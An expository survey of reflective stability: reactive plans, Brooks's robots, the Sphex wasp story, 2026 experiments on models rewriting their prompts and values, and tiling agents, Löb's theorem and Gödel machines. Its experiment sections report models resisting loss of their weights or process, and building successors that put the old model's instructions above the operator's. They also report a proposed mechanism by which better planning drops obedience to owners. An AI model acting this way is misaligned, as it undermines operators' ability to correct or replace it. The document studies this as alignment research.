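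Jonsson and Bäckström's *On the Size of Reactive Plans* supplied the proof about useful plans that these arguments lacked. It showed that some planning problems have no universal plan that is small, fast and complete, unless the "polynomial hierarchy" collapses, which most complexity theorists believe it does not. A plan is small and fast if its memory and its time per decision grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is complete if it always reaches the goal in a finite number of steps when the goal is reachable.

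The proof encodes logic puzzles as planning problems. A puzzle is solved by setting every variable to true or false so that a list of conditions holds, and the robot reaches its goal by setting the variables this way. A small, fast and complete plan would solve every puzzle of a given size quickly, which would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse. The result holds even when no action undoes the effect of another.

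The problem is easy without the limit on memory, because an exponentially large table arranged as a decision tree can give the right action quickly. It is also easy without the limit on time, because a planner can recompute the shortest solution at every step and take only its first action. This needs little memory but may take far too long.

The proof covers any mechanism of limited size and speed, so it applies to planners and people as well as tables. No embedded agent can be general in the sense of quickly solving every solvable problem. A planner's advantage is that it can spend longer on a situation that nobody anticipated, and Ginsberg suggests that this ability separates cognitive behaviour from other behaviour. The table robot spends the same time on a strange reading as on a familiar one, and its answer was fixed before the robot entered the warehouse.

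### Robots without a central model

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) extends the case for reactive systems from simulated blocks to robots in real buildings. He divides a robot's control system into parts that run in parallel, each connecting perception directly to action. One part might steer away from obstacles while another makes the robot wander. The parts interact little, and no central program collects their information or makes a plan. His group's mobile robots operated without supervision in ordinary offices, where people move chairs and leave doors open.

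These robots are better evidence of embeddedness than Blockhead is, because they had to cope with real sensors and furniture. They also show that a reactive machine can handle disturbances its designer never listed, as long as its existing reactions happen to suit them. But getting around an office is a narrow ability, and the robots' success at it doesn't show that they could do an unrelated task.

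The stability of Brooks's robots depends entirely on their never having to choose between successor control programs. The historical review *Intelligence without Representation* quotes Brooks's reply to critics who accused him of banning all internal representation. He said he allowed partial models of the world but rejected any explicit representation of goals inside the machine. A robot built on this principle has nothing with which to compare a successor's goal. If it had to choose between two new control programs, its designer might know which one preserved its purpose, but the robot would have no basis for preferring that one.

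### The digger wasp

Philosophers and computer scientists often use a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* to show how rigid a reactive creature can be. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to inspect. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. According to the story, she will do this forty times without pulling the cricket straight in. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

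*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the original observations, which were much less consistent than the popular account. The French naturalist Henri Fabre did report forty repetitions in 1879, but he also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. Two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, tested a related wasp that broke the routine on the fifth trial one day and after seven repetitions on another. A popular science book of 1931 gave Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer whose 1963 book became the usual source for the story, listed the 1931 book among his references but left out the Peckhams' result.

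In the most systematic test, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as fifteen positions each. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all fifteen times, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly an adaptation, because prey can get stuck if the wasp drags it in backwards. Some other digger wasps use the trip inside to turn round.

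Keijzer concludes that the story gives a misleading picture of wasps. It is also a poor example of a fixed reactive system. Another digger wasp, *Ammophila adriaansei*, tends several nests at once, and a single inspection of a nest affects how many caterpillars she brings to it that day and the next. One wasp of a related species was nesting on a steep slope, where her caterpillar slid away six times as she turned to grab it. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the entrance and held it with her legs while she turned.

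Like the sponge, digger wasps are embedded and very narrow compared with people. But their behaviour changes with experience, so they are not stable by incapacity in every respect. The cricket test can't show whether they are stable by refusal, because it moves the prey but never offers the wasp a different goal.

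## Experiments on AI systems that can revise their own values

Experiments have begun to test whether AI systems keep their values when given some influence over those values. Researchers describe a different goal to a language model and ask whether it would accept it, or let the model edit the written instructions that guide it.

Larsen's comment grouped the machine-learning systems of its day with sponges. A language model's weights don't change while people are using it, so whatever values those systems had were stable only because the systems couldn't revise them. Developers have since built agents, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, that can rewrite their own instructions and tools, though usually not their weights.

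A model's written statements about its values are weak evidence of how it will act. Its answer to a hypothetical choice is somewhat better evidence, and its behaviour when the choice is real is better still.

### How better planning could undo a goal

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, an early attempt to measure reflective stability, tested models from 2024 and earlier. It also proposes a way an AI system could drop its goals simply by becoming better at planning.

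The warehouse robot's plan is like a stack, with broad aims at the top and immediate steps at the bottom: follow the owner's instructions, sort the boxes, take the short aisle, drive forward. If a pallet blocks the short aisle, the robot should abandon that route and go back to "sort the boxes" to find another. The paper calls this "stepping back".

Under the proposed counterfactual priority change criterion, an agent should step back if replanning from some level of the stack, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. Stepping back earlier wastes time working out the same plan again, while stepping back later wastes time on a plan the agent will abandon. Training on long tasks should therefore reward agents that approximately follow this rule.

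The rule is dangerous because it applies to every level of the stack. Suppose the robot that learned to aim for green lamps follows its owner's instructions only because doing so has always served that aim. Once the owner moves the lamps, replanning from the top of the stack would change what the robot does next, so the rule requires it to reconsider following instructions. A worse planner that reconsidered only its routes would have kept obeying.

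This can happen only if the agent holds a broad aim that it would drop if it examined it, and steps back from broad aims as readily as from narrow ones. The second condition is easier to doubt. The researchers speculate that long tasks such as research require a very general habit of stepping back, but developers might be able to train an agent that reconsiders how it carries out its instructions without reconsidering the instructions themselves. Replanning at every level before every action would also be slow, so the researchers expect real agents only to approximate this rule.

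Their first experiment tested whether models change approach when the rule requires it. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 solved quadratic equations, starting with factoring and switching to the quadratic formula if factoring failed. The researchers divided each solution into 50-character steps and asked the model at each step whether it should change approach. A model that followed the rule perfectly would answer yes only at the moment it switched. GPT-4's rate of yes answers rose just before the switch, roughly as the rule implies, while GPT-3.5-turbo's did not.

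This result is fragile. Different wordings of the question gave significantly different answers, and the researchers chose one wording arbitrarily. They also say that they used only equations that don't factor, yet two equations printed in the paper do:

$$5x^2 - 50x + 125 = 5(x-5)^2 \qquad 2x^2 - 32x + 78 = 2(x-3)(x-13)$$

In the second case, GPT-3.5-turbo had already found both roots when it recommended trying something else. Some of its odd answers may therefore come from problems that needed no change of approach.

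The second experiment was a gambling game. Four models chose repeatedly among three levers whose payouts varied randomly around averages of 50, 100 and 150. The models tended to pull one lever over and over until the researchers told them to try each. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, no version of GPT-4 was consistently best, and no model reliably settled on the most profitable lever.

The first two experiments measured planning, and only the third concerned preferences. In it, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were shown pairs of cards from the game Dominion and chose which card they preferred. Some answers formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A player with these preferences might pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the original card and less money. The researchers pointed out the cycles and asked whether the model wanted to remove them. Across 50 random sets of cards, GPT-4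 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. It also chose to remove them 100% of the time under all six wordings of the question, which GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

The researchers infer that more capable models are more likely to abandon unstable preferences once they examine them, and that this could include unstable alignment. The card game gives little support for the claim about alignment. A player who wants to win should remove a cycle, because it gets in the way of winning. GPT-4's answers are consistent with an agent that revises its methods to serve a fixed goal, and the researchers did not ask it whether it wanted to keep trying to win. The experiment also recorded only what the models said they would change, and it compared too few models to establish a trend: just two, both long out of date.

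### Models that write their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let each of six newer models write its own system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model reads before a conversation begins.

Every run started with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one and tried it out in conversations with a copy of itself. It could then adopt the draft, discard it, or end the run by declaring that no further change would help. Otherwise, the run normally stopped after 20 adopted prompts. The instructions came in three versions, which asked the model to make itself better, to make itself happier, or to do whatever it liked. Each of the six models did three runs with each version, for a total of 54 runs.

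| Model | Runs it chose to end (of 9) | Drafts it discarded | New prompt better / old prompt better / no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 72% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 16% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 44% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

The last column comes from a separate check on the runs in which improvement was requested. The same model answered a question under an old prompt and under its replacement, then judged the two answers without being told which prompt had produced each. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

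Stroganov had a language model analyse the first and last prompts of every run to identify the values the models wrote down. Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs. Helpfulness did too for every model except GPT-4o, which included it in four. No model wrote down a value that favoured deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power.

These shared values changed more during the runs than the paper's summary suggests. The summary describes them as stable, even in one GPT-4o run that continued for 101 prompts. But a search for words related to honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty found that 22 of the 54 runs dropped at least one of these four after including it. That is 46% of the 48 runs that could have dropped one, since the other six adopted only one prompt.

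A value can persist even when the prompt no longer names it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 371 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It dropped the terms for helpfulness and uncertainty, but in the model's own tests this prompt worked as well as a 50-word version.

The task had a larger effect on whom the prompts were about. On average, 99% of the prompts in the improvement runs mentioned the user, compared with 31% in the happiness runs. When told to pursue their own happiness, most models stopped writing about users. They were partly following the instructions, which said that the user's happiness was not the goal, but the result shows how easily a short instruction can displace an aim that looks universal.

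The values that did persist probably came from the weights. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any self-written prompt (the sixth was no longer available). Each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than any other model's answers. Each model could keep rewriting its prompt and still return to much the same values, largely because it could not edit its weights.

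It is also unclear how much the prompts affected behaviour. In all 20 comparisons, GPT-4o had no consistent preference between answers written under its old and new prompts. If replacing much of a prompt makes so little difference, keeping the word "honesty" in it may not matter much either. The comparisons measured answer quality, so they can't settle whether the models acted honestly.

The runs show that some stated values lasted when a model was free to remove them from its prompt, but they don't test whether it would resist a replacement, because nobody offered it a prompt with a different goal. Claude Opus 4.5 discarded 63 of its 88 drafts and stopped early in most runs, which looks more like refusal, but it had written those drafts itself and stopped because it found no evidence that further changes would help. Each condition had only three runs, so one different outcome would change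 a model's stopping rate for that condition by 33 percentage points.

### Agents that edit their value statements

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) mainly measures behaviour. Its agent used Claude Opus 5 to write a program for a task and improve it over 15 sessions. At the start of each session, the agent read a short statement of values.

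Four of the statements came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. The "openness" statement told the agent to prefer bold changes, while the "conservation" statement told it to reuse proven approaches. The other two were based on self-enhancement and self-transcendence. For comparison, some agents read irrelevant text of a similar length, and others read a sentence saying they had no values.

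In the main experiments, the agents could not change these statements. One task, from a programming contest, was to write a program that draws a polygon under certain constraints. All ten openness runs outscored all ten conservation runs, and the two groups settled on different kinds of algorithm. A few lines of text can therefore change what an agent does, at least when the text concerns how the agent should work.

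In a follow-up on the same task, the agents could edit their value statement in every session and pass the new version on to the next session. Liang and colleagues again ran each of the six starting statements ten times, with the same safety rules and scoring. The gap between the highest and lowest average scores shrank from 60,383 points to 20,391, about a third of its former size. The openness group's average fell from 571,927 to 557,242, and the conservation group's rose from 511,544 to 536,851. The other four groups showed no detectable change.

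The evidence for these two shifts is moderate. If editing made no difference, a change at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance with a probability of 0.009 in the openness group and 0.045 in the conservation group. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but there were six groups to compare. A cautious correction divides the threshold by six, to about 0.0083, and neither probability is below that.

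The experiment measured convergence in the agents' scores, which does not show that their values converged. In a preliminary reading, most of the edited statements had become highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length. Two agents could have kept opposite attitudes to risk and still scored alike, because the statements they were reading now contained mostly advice about polygons.

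The agents could have left their value statements alone, but they generally edited them. This counts as instability if the value statement was their goal. But if the goal was a high score and the statement was only a way of working, even an agent with a perfectly stable goal might edit the statement, just as the warehouse robot would replace a poor method for estimating a box's weight. In that case, the openness agents edited badly, since their scores fell.

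The experiment therefore shows actual change that affected behaviour, but it did not test refusal, because nobody proposed a replacement that the agents could turn down. It also covers only one task and one model, and a paragraph in a file is probably much easier to change than whatever values a model has in its weights.

### Approving or refusing a change

Hao and Ho (2026) came closer to Yudkowsky's definition of reflective stability in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, which asked models whether they would approve a change to themselves and what kind of successor they would build.

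Hao and Ho suspected that the answers would depend on what a model takes "I" to mean. A model that identifies with its weights ceases to exist when every copy of them is deleted, while a model that identifies with its goal loses nothing as long as some other system keeps pursuing that goal. They therefore took five openly available models and further trained a separate copy of each on each of five self-descriptions, which produced 25 altered models. Each description consisted of 1,200 short dialogues that covered only what "I" refers to and when it ends. Hao and Ho filtered out any dialogue that expressed a wish or a value judgment.

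The models then read short scenarios. In one, an operator proposes replacing the model's goal with another that meets the team's requirements equally well, and leaves the decision to the model. Hao and Ho collected 64 answers per model to each scenario of this kind. The table gives averages over the five models.

| What the model learned to call "I" | Change in how often it refused to lose that thing | Approved being shut down and replaced by an identical copy | Made its successor a continuation of itself |
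|---|---|---|---|
| Its weights | +45 points | 74% | 11% |
| Its running process | +52 points | 11% | 10% |
| Its family of models | +27 points | 74% | 48% |
| Its goal | +8 points | 95% | 44% |
| Its preferences | +24 points | 84% | 43% |
| Nothing (no further training) | Baseline | 47% | 4% |

The extra training made models more protective of the particular thing they had learned to identify with, but not more resistant to change in general. In 14 of the 20 other combinations of self-description and proposed change, models refused less often than before. The models that identified with their family became 17 to 35 points less likely to refuse each of the other changes, including a change of goal. Training that contains nothing for or against a goal can therefore weaken a model's stated resistance to losing it. This selectivity is compatible with shard theory's prediction that learned drives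 protect themselves, if each drive responds only to changes that concern it.

Goals showed the smallest increase, but a fifth of the baseline average for that figure is based on only nine answers. Before the extra training, gpt-oss-120b, one of the five models, gave a decision in 9 of its 64 answers about replacing its goal, and Hao and Ho left the other 55 out of the calculation.

The models that identified with their goal were the most willing to let an identical copy replace them, with 95% approval. A realistic planner would make the same choice, because it cares whether its goal is achieved, regardless of which machine achieves it. Approval fell to 52% when the replacement was an unrelated system with a different goal.

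In another scenario, models had to configure a more capable successor. Before the extra training, in 96% of answers they chose a successor that follows the operator. After they learned to identify with their goal, this fell to 46%. In 44% of answers they made the successor a continuation of themselves, and in the remaining 10% they chose one that would put the old model's instructions above the operator's.

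In the final scenario, the model held the only remaining copy of whatever it identified with, and could either pass it on to its successor or give the successor a different one. Models that identified with their goal chose to pass it on in 98% of answers. Models without extra training were asked about their preferences instead, and also chose to pass them on in 98% of answers. So even an ordinary model says it would build a successor with its own preferences, which is close to what reflective stability requires.

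But the choice was easy, because the scenario attached no disadvantage to keeping the old preferences and no advantage to adopting new ones. An agent that was only reflectively consistent, like the warehouse satisficer, might give the same answer. To show stability, a model would have to keep its preferences when a successor without them looked attractive in other ways.

Models trained to identify with a goal, a set of preferences or a family seemed to care more about passing on that thing itself than about passing on the way of talking about it. When the models in the experiment prepared training data for a successor, they favoured their own self-description in 67% to 88% of answers, compared with the 14% expected from choosing at random among the seven options. That result could mean that 1,200 dialogues about being a goal simply make a model more likely to pick any option that mentions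 goals. But when the final scenario let models teach a successor to identify with a *different* goal, set of preferences or family, those trained to identify with these three things took that option in only 2% to 3% of answers, which counts against this explanation.

These choices are all hypothetical, because no model could act on its answer. Another language model classified the answers. Hao and Ho also trained each altered model only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. Their study does let models refuse a proposed change, but only in words.

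Other work from 2026 also suggests that how a model describes itself affects its preferences. According to Hao and Ho, Chua and colleagues trained models to claim that they are conscious and found that this changed the models' preferences about shutdown, deletion and monitoring. Douglas and colleagues used system prompts to change what models identified with, and argued that this can alter behaviour as much as changing their goals does.

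### Where the systems of 2026 belong

Larsen's label "not general" fits much less well than it did in 2022. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, the same model worked on six tasks: drawing polygons, packing circles, matching product records, finding equations, and playing 2048 and a hard version of Tetris. With the openness statement, its programs scored above the winning human entry on the polygon problem. At 2048 and Tetris, they did worse than neural networks other researchers had trained for those games. Every task was a programming problem with a numerical score, so the results are evidence of breadth within programming and not of the full generality Larsen had in mind, although the model is still far more general than a sponge.

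These systems also help build other systems. Hao and Ho wrote in 2026 that models increasingly generate training data, evaluate new versions and steer training runs. In their own study, which changed how models describe themselves, they wrote 100 starting questions and defined the self-descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote the answers that the altered models learned from, Claude Opus 5 rephrased the questions and checked the dialogues, and Claude Fable 5.1 helped write the training code.

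Like every real machine, these systems are embedded. Whether they are stable depends on what counts as part of the system. A language model alone, with fixed weights, is stable in the way a sponge is, because it cannot change those weights. An agent that includes an editable prompt or value statement is less stable, because agents often change that text when they are free to. A model that helps train its successor can influence the successor's weights, but the evidence on this case so far consists of models' answers to hypothetical scenarios.

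The most capable systems of 2026 therefore resemble the agents Larsen expected from local search more than they resemble his sponge. They are embedded and fairly general, and nobody has established whether they would keep their goals. Training produced them by local search, so this is roughly what his claim implies.

A stronger test of stability by refusal would give a system a real choice between two successors, one with its present goal and one that was more capable but had a different goal. None of these studies included such a choice. The choice would also be harder than those in Hao and Ho's scenarios, where the text states which successor has the model's goal, because a real system would have to work that out from the successor's program or behaviour.

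## Proving that a successor can be trusted

If a successor's program is small enough, an agent can judge it by checking every case. The warehouse robot could read a table with one row for each of its million sensor readings and confirm that no row puts a box on the wrong shelf. A much cleverer successor would be too complex to check this way, and it would find ways of sorting boxes the robot had never thought of. The robot would therefore need a general reason to expect good results from whatever the successor decided to do.

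Researchers look for such reasons in tiling results. An agent design tiles if agents with that design approve successors that share it, and those successors do the same, as one shape of tile repeats across a floor.

### Trust without prediction

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) announced a mathematical paper he wrote with Marcello Herreshoff. The paper introduced two requirements for a satisfying tiling result, the Vingean principle and the naturalistic principle.

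The Vingean principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who remarked that it is hard to write characters much cleverer than their author. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport write in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that a tiling result has to allow for a parent that can't predict what its child will do and must rely on more abstract facts about the child. For example, a weak chess player can't predict every move of a champion program, because anyone who could would be able to play as well as the program does, but the weak player can still be confident that the program will win.

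Under the naturalistic principle, the parent treats the child as an ordinary part of the world and judges building it by its consequences, like any other action. This excludes special rules such as "approve any exact copy of me". It also fits the requirement in *Embedded Agency* that an embedded agent reason about itself as a physical system like any other.

Larsen's trajectory planner keeps its goal without meeting the Vingean principle, because it predicts everything its altered self would do. An embedded planner can't predict all of that, so it needs another basis for trusting its successor.

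### Löb's theorem

Suppose the robot takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, meaning that it will never lead to a box on the wrong shelf. It writes its proofs in a formal theory T, which consists of axioms about arithmetic, computers and the warehouse, along with rules for drawing conclusions. The robot is considering a child that thinks faster but uses the same theory and the same rule. It would like to reason as follows:

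1. The child will take an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. So if the child takes action b, T proves that b is safe.
3. Whatever T proves is true.
4. So b is safe.

The robot can establish the first step by reading the child's program. The third step is the difficulty. The robot's own proof has to be in T, so for every action b, T must prove the statement "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". This seems harmless, but the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 what follows from it:

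$$\text{If } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P.$$

T ⊢ X means that T proves X, and □P is the statement "T proves P". Whenever T proves "if P is provable in T, then P", it also proves P.

The proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P", and add "P is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory can prove that T doesn't prove P. T fails to prove P exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory can prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves P.

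Let P be "driving into the cabinet is safe". If T contains the statement the robot needs about this action, T proves that driving into the cabinet is safe. The same goes for every other action, so requiring the robot to prove that an action is safe no longer rules out any action. A theory that contained such a statement for every P would also prove that 0 = 1, and from that it could prove every statement.

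LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the Löbian obstacle as a logical agent's inability to establish trust in its successors by proving that their conclusions will be true. Löb's theorem limits what the agent can prove, but the successors' conclusions may still be true. A mathematician who works in a formal theory T every day may have good grounds to believe that whatever T proves is true, but if T is consistent, it can't prove this in general about itself.

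An agent with a fixed program may face a version of the same problem. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that any agent that takes in information is, in a sense, modifying itself. Another argued that a sophisticated agent should gather information because it expects this to improve its decisions. When the robot drives to the corner to see whether the short aisle is clear, it relies on its later, better-informed self to choose a sensible route. A third commenter proposed fixing how the agent thinks and decides and letting only its beliefs change, but acknowledged that the goal has meaning only in terms of beliefs, so changing them could still change what the goal means.

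### Why ask for proof

Yudkowsky objects to replacing proof with testing because testing leaves a separate risk at every rewrite. Suppose each tested program has an independent 1% chance of containing a disastrous error. The robot's chance of surviving 100 rewrites is then 0.99^100, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. If the robot accepts only proved rewrites, and there is a 1% chance that its axioms are wrong, it takes that risk once, so its chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites is still 99%, as long as it makes no mistakes in checking its proofs.

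Yudkowsky restricts this argument to an early stage, when the AI system changes programs inside a computer chip. A chip is close to deterministic, so statements about it can be nearly as exact as statements of arithmetic. No one could write comparably exact axioms for a warehouse. The robot might prove that a new program correctly calculates the distance to a shelf, but it could not prove that nobody will move the shelf.

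### Chains of weaker theories

The robot can avoid Löb's theorem by trusting only theories that are weaker than its own. Let T₀ be the basic theory. T₁ adds axioms under which whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. A robot that uses T₁₀₀ can complete its argument about a child that uses T₉₉, because its axioms include "whatever T₉₉ proves is true".

The child can approve only a grandchild that uses T₉₈ or something weaker, so each generation can prove less than its parent. After 100 rewrites, the robot's descendant uses T₀ and can't approve any successor that acts on its own proofs. Starting at a higher level only delays this point. That is true even for levels above all the finite ones, because every descending sequence of these levels also stops after a finite number of steps.

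Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains two ways round this. One is an endless chain of theories, which a designer can build by counting down from a number that probably doesn't exist. That number, x, is the position of the first proof that ends in a contradiction in a list of all the proofs in standard set theory. Mathematicians expect that no such proof exists, but the theories in the chain can't rule one out. Under the nth theory, if x exists, x − n levels of trust remain. Each theory can then show that the next one is reliable, at least about claims that something never happens, such as a box going on the wrong shelf. If set theory is consistent, x doesn't exist and the countdown never ends. The theories still become slightly weaker with each generation.

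The other workaround lets every generation use the same theory. It adds a symbol κ (kappa) for the number of levels of trust that remain. When the parent reasons about what the child will prove, it replaces κ with κ − 1. The parent and child can still share every axiom because the theory never specifies the value of κ. For any particular value, some generation would be the last, but the theory doesn't determine which.

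*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) revives an older idea of having the parent prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, rather than prove safety directly. Someone outside the system who trusts the theory can then conclude that the future actions will be safe. The agent itself still can't draw that conclusion for every action, because it would need the statements that Löb's theorem makes useless.

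These methods deal with the contradiction, but Yudkowsky presents them as partial solutions. The paper extends them to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows and, very crudely, to environments that involve chance. It leaves open how a self-modifying agent that uses probabilities should make decisions.

One reason this is hard is that new evidence can lower a probability as well as raise it. Logic is monotonic, meaning that new premises never cancel an old conclusion, so a robot can let an untrusted program suggest proofs and accept any that it verifies. But if there are five reports that a new gripper works and five that it fails, an untrusted program can make the gripper look excellent by passing on only the favourable ones, without making a false statement.

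The other gap is that an agent with limited computing power can't find the best possible successor, so it can't insist on one. If it accepts any successor that is good enough, it may approve designs quite unlike its own, as the warehouse satisficer did when it approved a maximizer. Yudkowsky considers a third rule, from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but calls it underspecified.

### The Gödel machine

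Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, described the Gödel machine in 2003. It starts with one program that acts in its environment and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its environment, its utility function and its own initial software, including the proof searcher.

The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. If it finds both, the machine switches. Any part of the software can change, including the proof searcher.

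A Gödel machine must compare a rewrite with continued searching, which makes its rule stricter than "accept any improvement". Suppose the warehouse robot finds a program that sorts two more boxes a day but locks the cabinet against later changes. A search that keeps every gain would install it. A Gödel machine would first have to prove that two extra boxes a day were worth more than anything it might find by waiting. Schmidhuber therefore argued that a Gödel machine's rewrites are globally optimal, relative to its axioms and to what it can prove.

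Because of that qualification, the machine never installs a program that is better but not provably better. Both sides of the comparison also depend on the machine's later rewrites, which it would base on proofs it hasn't found yet. To show in general that those rewrites will be good, it would have to show that whatever it proves is true, so it runs into the Löbian obstacle. It can still make changes whose benefits it can establish without assuming that everything it proves is true.

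The Gödel machine is closer to embedded than AIXI because it runs on a finite computer and its axioms cover that computer. But it also needs true axioms about everything else that affects its utility, so it is general only in environments that someone can describe with such axioms. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't need them, but because it relies on tests instead of proofs, each rewrite again carries a separate risk of error.

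One commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that this kind of work would ever matter. They suggested that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of advanced AI, so a result about one of them would probably be irrelevant. They compared the work to a paper on keeping the Chinese economy growing, since an economy is also a powerful system that improves itself. They thought it better to wait until people knew what advanced AI would look like.

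Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this in the post. He argued that knowing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power isn't enough to build Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion. But someone who couldn't describe perfect play even with unlimited computing power would be confused about the game and couldn't hope to build a practical program. He admitted that stable self-modification might turn out differently from chess.

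The objection is still fairly convincing about formal proof, since the language models and coding agents of 2026 don't choose their actions by proving theorems. It is less convincing about the Vingean principle, which applies to any agent that builds something it can't predict.

### Probability in place of proof

A parent that requires proof needs all of its child's conclusions to be true, but one that uses probabilities can accept a weaker condition, such as the child's estimates being right on average. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This observation removed an obstacle, but Armstrong did not show that any particular agent tiles.

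Some paradoxes remain even when the robot assigns probabilities to sentences. Consider the sentence "The robot gives this sentence a probability below one half." If the robot knows exactly that it gives the sentence 0.4, it should be certain that the sentence is true, and if it knows exactly that it gives 0.6, it should be certain that the sentence is false, so both probabilities lead to a contradiction. The robot can avoid this if it knows its own probabilities only approximately, because it can then give the sentence a probability of about one half without knowing whether that probability is below one half. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a framework for this approximate self-knowledge in 2013, though no computer could feasibly run it.

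Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, provides something similar with an ordinary program. It treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical claim pays one dollar if the claim is true, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 0.3. The traders are simple programs, each of which looks for a pattern that the prices don't reflect. The market must set prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

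Logical induction requires only that the robot not be easy to exploit. It replaces an older standard, which required that nobody be able to construct a set of bets certain to make money from the robot. Demski and colleagues explain that the older standard assumes a reasoner has already worked out everything that follows from its beliefs. The robot hasn't, so somebody with a faster computer could always win money from it.

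A logical inductor also trusts its future beliefs. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that a certain route is the shortest, and it will keep calculating until Friday. On the assumption that its probability on Friday will be above 0.9, the robot now gives the claim a probability of about 0.9 or higher. It doesn't need to know what it will calculate before then, so its trust satisfies the Vingean principle.

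The guarantee is approximate and becomes exact only in the limit, as the inductor keeps running. It doesn't specify how long this will take, and early prices can be almost anything. It also covers only beliefs, not actions. The robot would be wrong to install a successor that aims to make staples, even if the successor had excellent beliefs about routes that the robot was right to trust.

Logical induction keeps much of the generality that an agent needs, because it learns to exploit any pattern that an efficient program can find. It is also better suited to embedded agents than AIXI, since a computer inside the world could run it. But it would run far too slowly to be useful, and it has no goal, and turning it into an agent requires a decision theory.

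### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

Demski and colleagues study when an agent that follows a given decision theory would want to change itself. They say that a parent agent trusts a child agent if it doesn't prefer to modify the child when it has the opportunity. Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation.

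Counterfactual mugging illustrates the difference. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so under most decision theories the agent should refuse. An agent that foresaw this refusal before the toss would want to rewrite itself so that it would pay. A UDT agent already pays after heads, so it has no reason to make this change.

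Dai's theory has two versions. UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, the one with the highest expected utility as a response to the current observation. UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy at once, with an action for every possible observation.

The proof for UDT 1.1 is easy. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's utility depends only on the behaviour it produces. For every policy that involves rewriting the agent, there is another in which the agent only behaves as if it had rewritten itself. The two policies produce the same behaviour, so they have the same utility, and the agent never strictly prefers the real rewrite.

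Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one huge calculation settles every decision in advance, so the agent never has to trust its future decisions, which violates the spirit of the Vingean principle. An embedded agent of any complexity also couldn't do the calculation, because it would have far too many policies to compare.

UDT 1.0 avoids this calculation but can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It receives $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 0.8 probability that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth 0.8 × 5 = $4 and pressing green is worth 0.2 × 10 = $2. It therefore presses red and may end up with $5 when it could have had $10, so it would have a reason to rewrite itself.

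Any proof for UDT 1.0 must therefore exclude such failures. Demski and colleagues' first attempt assumes that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good. They criticize their own premise as a bold assumption that the agent's decisions are good, which leaves nothing for the proof to explain.

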